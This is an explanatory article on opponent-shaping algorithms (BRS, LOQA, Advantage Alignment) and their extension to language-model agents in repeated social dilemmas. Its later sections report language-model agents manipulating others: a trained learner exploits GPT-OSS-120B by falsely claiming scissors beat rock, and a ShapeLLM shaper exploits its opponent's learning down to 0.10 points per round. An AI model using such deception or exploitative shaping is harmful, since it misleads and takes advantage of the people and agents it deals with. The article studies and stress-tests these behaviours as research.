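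Three seeds are also very few. If one BRS run in three failed, three successes in a row would still happen about 30% of the time. The results therefore can't establish that BRS is reliable, although its agents behaved consistently while the six POLA agents were split. Training many more agents would take a long time. In their LOQA experiments, Aghajohari and colleagues needed 48 hours to train a BRS agent and 8 hours to train a POLA agent.

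### Is the Coin Game a good test?

Khan, Willi and colleagues argued in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2024) that the Coin Game is inadequate for studying long interactions in which cooperation takes many steps. They developed Shaper, an opponent-shaping agent whose memory carries over from one game to the next while its opponent learns, and compared it with a version of the Good Shepherd agent that has no memory.

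In the Coin Game, an agent without memory earned 5.44 per game against naive learners, compared with 4.63 for Shaper. Khan and colleagues found that the current position often shows what happened before, so an agent can punish a defection it can't remember. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players almost certainly raced for the same coin and a new one appeared under them. One of them must have been after the other's colour, which is a defection.

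They then tried two games that, unlike the Coin Game, showed a difference between Shaper and the memoryless agent. The first was a larger gridworld version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players see only part of the grid and gather resources before they interact. Shaper earned 22.4 and its opponent 21.5, while the memoryless agent earned 16.2 and its opponent 24.4. The second was a similar version of matching pennies, a zero-sum game, where Shaper could gain an advantage but the memoryless agent couldn't.

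Khan and colleagues also noticed that an experienced agent can stop a new opponent from learning by reaching every coin first. The agent then seems to have shaped the opponent, when the opponent just had no chance to earn anything. This second objection doesn't affect the main BRS result, because MCTS plans its moves and doesn't learn.

The first objection applies here too, though perhaps less strongly. In the version that BRS uses, each coin taken is replaced by one of the other colour, whereas Khan and colleagues replace it with one of the same colour, so an agent can't necessarily infer the same things from the same positions. But on a 3×3 grid, a chance to retaliate comes within a few steps. The BRS agents learned to respond to a recent, easily visible defection. The experiment doesn't test whether the method can teach an agent to recognise a slow or hidden defection and respond much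 later.

### Other limits of the method

Aghajohari and colleagues tested BRS only with two players, and say that extending it to more is non-trivial. They suggest treating all the opponents as one combined detective, but haven't tried this. A combined detective would act as if the opponents had the same interests. In a real group, each member may prefer to let the others cooperate, and an agent that retaliates against everyone for one member's defection also punishes the members who cooperated.

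The self-play term relies on symmetry, since the same policy must play both sides. In an asymmetric game, designers could train a second policy for the other side and reward both for the sum of their returns, without changing the detective. But the highest total may leave one player with very little, so maximising the sum would not guarantee the even split that it encourages in the Coin Game.

Training also requires access to the agent's policy and a simulator in which the detective can play the game forward from any point. These are needed only during training, when the designers control both networks. The finished agent needs neither the simulator nor its opponent's parameters. POLA also needs a simulator. Zhao and colleagues assumed full knowledge of how the game works, but noted that a learned model of the environment could in principle replace it. A learned model might also work for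 BRS, but the detective would then learn its replies from the model's predictions, and any error in predicting how the agent's retaliation plays out would distort what the agent learns.

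## May 2024 to 2026: successors, language-model agents and cooperative AI

BRS is slow to train, largely because of the detective's simulations. In May 2024, a month after BRS appeared, four of its five authors introduced Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (LOQA), a method that needs less compute. Aghajohari and colleagues describe LOQA as "strongly inspired" by BRS.

### LOQA: an assumed opponent instead of a detective

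LOQA keeps the two-term gradient of BRS but has no detective to train. Aghajohari and colleagues assume that the opponent picks actions in proportion to the exponential of their expected value:

π₂(b | s) ≈ exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

The sum runs over all actions b′ open to the opponent. Q₂(s, b) is the opponent's expected return if it takes action b in situation s and both players then follow their current policies. The agent's later moves affect that return, so the agent can make an action more attractive by rewarding it.

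In the Prisoner's Dilemma without discounting, an opponent whose later moves are random earns 2g − 1 more by cooperating now than by defecting. Under the formula, this opponent cooperates 27% of the time with an agent that ignores its moves (g = 0) and 73% of the time with a tit-for-tat agent (g = 1). As with the detective, even a small rise in g makes the opponent cooperate more.

LOQA's agent estimates the opponent's values from the games they have just played, so it doesn't need simulated continuations, but its model of the opponent is cruder. The detective in Best Response Shaping looks for the best reply to the agent's whole policy, while LOQA assumes an opponent that only favours better next moves. LOQA can't shape players who choose moves in some other way, and it works only with discrete actions.

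On the usual 3×3 Coin Game board, LOQA agents earned about 0.3 points per step with each other and lost 0.05 against always-defect. Training took about 2 hours, compared with 8 for POLA. (An appendix to the paper gives only 15 minutes for the Coin Game runs.)

Aghajohari and colleagues also tried boards of up to 7×7, where retaliation takes more steps and agents are less likely to discover it through random play. They ran LOQA, POLA and M-FOS, the method from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, three times each. To compare boards, they multiplied returns by the greatest possible distance to a coin. To meet their strong threshold, agents had to score at least 0.2 on this scale when trained agents played each other and at least −0.2 against always-defect. Every LOQA run met it on boards up to 6×6, and two of three did on 7×7. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any board larger than 3×3. The researchers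 chose this threshold with LOQA's high returns in mind. They also kept the published POLA and M-FOS settings for every board, so tuning might narrow the gap.

The comparison did not include BRS, so how well it scales remains unmeasured. In the Coin Game, the detective simulated only four steps ahead, but on a 7×7 board a coin can be six steps away. BRS would probably need longer simulations there, which would make it even slower.

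### Advantage Alignment: reciprocity in one formula

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The advantage of a move is the return it brings minus the return the player expected in that situation. Policy gradient makes moves with a positive advantage more probable. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step t, A₁(t), with

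A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [ Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] · A₂(t)

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k, A₂ is the opponent's advantage and β sets the strength of the added term. The bracket measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting most. If it has gone well, the added term favours moves that help the opponent. If it has gone badly, the term favours moves that hurt the opponent.

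In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this produces tit-for-tat. If both players still choose at random, cooperating has an immediate advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the opponent. The table uses β = 2 and γ = 0.9, and includes only the previous round in the bracket.

| Previous round | Agent's advantage in that round | Modified advantage of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.5 | +0.31 |
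| Only the opponent cooperated | +1.5 | +1.93 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −1.5 | −2.93 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −1.31 |

The agent learns to cooperate after the opponent cooperates and to defect after the opponent defects. A naive learner would use −0.5 in every row and learn to defect. But if the strength β is below about 1.2, the first row also becomes negative.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA and LOQA contain similar products of the two players' advantages. The proof for LOLA requires a restrictive condition on how the opponent's parameters relate to its actions. For LOQA, the added term differs only by a factor that depends on how probable the opponent's moves were. They prove no such result for BRS, whose detective is a trained network without a fixed formula.

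Another of their theorems shows that the added term has no effect at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Permanent mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment has to steer away from it early in training. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, suggest why it often succeeds. While an agent is improving, its estimate of its expected return lags behind its play, so its estimated advantages are positive on average. The added term then favours helping the other player whatever that player has done, much as training on the sum of returns would. This bias fades as the estimates catch up.

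In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment agents did about as well as LOQA agents. The comparison included POLA and M-FOS but again not BRS. Commons Harvest was a harder test, in which seven players with a limited view gather apples from six bushes. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so greedy players can destroy the supply. Five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfishly trained reference agent scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63, and no other method exceeded 0.94. Duque and colleagues selected the best of ten training runs for each score, following the rules of an earlier contest, so the result doesn't show how reliably the training works.

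The 2026 investment study applied the method to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. The researchers first had to raise the effectiveness of climate spending to make the simulation a social dilemma. Advantage Alignment agents then ended with more total wealth than selfishly trained agents. Training on the sum of rewards worked poorly with more than two companies and two investors, so extending the BRS self-play term to larger groups in that way may also work poorly. The researchers left out BRS as "computationally prohibitive", citing its long training runs in the Coin Game, so the study does not show how well it would have performed.

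### Shaping opponents through experience alone

During training, BRS requires access to the agent's policy, and Advantage Alignment requires access to the other player's advantages. Independent developers may not share either. M-FOS avoids some of these requirements by treating learning itself as a game. Each move in this larger game is a choice of policy for the next ordinary game, and the reward is the return from that game. The opponent updates its policy between games, so an agent that maximises its total reward learns to influence those updates.

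*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* develops this idea for a single network with a long memory. The agent plays many games in a row while its opponent learns, and updates its parameters only at the end. It sees the opponent's moves but not its policy or learning rule. The opponent learns from a batch of parallel games, so one action by the agent can affect every later game in the batch. The new gradient credits the action for its effects on all of them. By comparison, M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game, and its agents ended up defecting in the paper's neural-network experiments.

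Learning-aware agents extort naive learners, but two extorting agents that train together push each other towards cooperation. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents reliably reached cooperation, whereas groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other.

The same paper explains why LOLA works with few look-ahead steps and fails with many. After a few steps, the imagined opponent still resembles the real one, which is also trying to shape the agent. After many steps, the imagined opponent has become a naive learner that is easy to shape, and the agent learns to extort it. BRS fits this pattern. Its detective acts as the easily shaped learner, and the self-play term adds an opponent that doesn't simply give in.

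Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, drop the explicit model of a learning opponent. They group BRS with methods that differentiate through an opponent's learning step, and criticise these methods for rigid assumptions about how the other player learns. This is only partly fair to BRS, which differentiates through the detective's reply, not a learning step. But BRS does assume an opponent that adapts to the agent without trying to shape the agent in return.

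Their agents played half their games against other learning agents and half against simple players with fixed, randomly drawn policies. No label identified the opponent, so an agent had to work out during the game which opponent it faced and how best to respond. The agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but defected if they received labels or never played against the simple players.

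Weis and colleagues then froze an agent that had learned to best-respond in this way and trained a new agent against it, which learned extortion. The ability to find a best response therefore doesn't protect an agent from exploitation, and can even lead others to exploit it. When two such extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation.

### Language models in social dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes an advantage language models might have over small networks, which get trapped in mutual defection. Language models begin with habits learned from human text, and these might help them escape that trap. Three of the paper's authors also wrote the BRS paper.

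They used three games of ten rounds each. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to make models less likely to recognise it. In the second, two players propose how to divide hats, books and balls that each values differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and the coins go to whoever values them more.

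Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to maximise their own rewards. Every model learned to play greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the models described their hands honestly and then demanded every coin.

Advantage Alignment gave better results with Qwen 2.5 7B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and retaliated against defectors. In the second game, they averaged 109.8 in self-play, about 86% of the maximum possible, compared with 82.5 for greedy players. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. "Cooperator" in the table means a model trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

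| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some joint reward in return for much better protection against greedy players. They also took more than an even share from cooperators.

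Piche and colleagues next repeated the BRS test with a learned best response in place of search. They froze one player and trained a Qwen model to earn as much as possible against it in Trust-and-Split. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI running at low reasoning effort, the learner began to profit after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended in similar exploitation. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the learner could not find a way to exploit them and came to cooperate.

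Failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists, but the same kind of learner did find one against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, so the test can detect at least some exploits. The contrast is less useful for comparing training methods, because the Advantage Alignment agents had trained on this game and GPT-OSS-120B had no special training for it.

The training was also unreliable. Two of eight Advantage Alignment runs turned greedy in each of the two bargaining games, and one of eight was unstable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating is hardly the best reply to a greedy agent, so if the frozen agents included the two greedy runs, the average result obscures some failures. Piche and colleagues also tried Olmo 3 7B with the settings they had used for Qwen, but all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text.

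As in BRS, the agents trained partly against stored earlier versions of themselves. Removing these opponents had made little difference to BRS in the Coin Game, but here it made the agents greedy in the second game. Without the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy even with the older opponents.

The models that Piche and colleagues trained had at most 8 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are much larger, and may be harder to fool with a false rule but also quicker to find such tricks.

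### Cooperative AI and the risk of manipulation

This research belongs to cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems with different goals can reach joint gains. Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out an agenda for the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Developers can decide how their own agent behaves, but not what other people's agents want. BRS suits this situation because it trains an agent to make cooperation the other agent's most profitable response. It also gives developers a way to test the agent before release, by freezing it and letting a selfish opponent optimise against it.

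Other researchers have since trained agents against frozen players. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use a frozen agent as a "cooperation teacher" for new learners that would otherwise defect. The frozen agent predicts how the other player will respond to each action and estimates that player's gain by imagining itself in the other role. It has learned one cooperative and one hostile policy, and switches between them based on the other player's behaviour, without seeing that player's rewards or policy. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reverses the arrangement and trains an agent to best-respond to frozen opponents that judge others by reputation.

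But influence over another player's behaviour can also be used to exploit them. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS and its successor Shaper to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B played repeated games. One updated its parameters after each 20-round episode, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes.

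In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point each per round. When one player was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. This is worse for the opponent than the extortion that Press and Dyson described, which leaves the other player at least as well off as mutual defection. The opponent could have guaranteed 1 point per round by always defecting, so the shaper had exploited how the opponent learned. Training against a good detective gives an agent little chance to learn this kind of manipulation, because a best response earns at least as much as always defecting would guarantee.

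The same method helped both players in Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag scores highest, but only if both players do it. Ordinary learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30 points, whereas a shaper and its opponent earned 3.96 each. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, it cooperated and led its opponent to cooperate too. The shaper's incentives determined whether its influence helped or harmed the other player. In BRS, a developer who wants an agent that takes most of the gain can leave out the self-play term.
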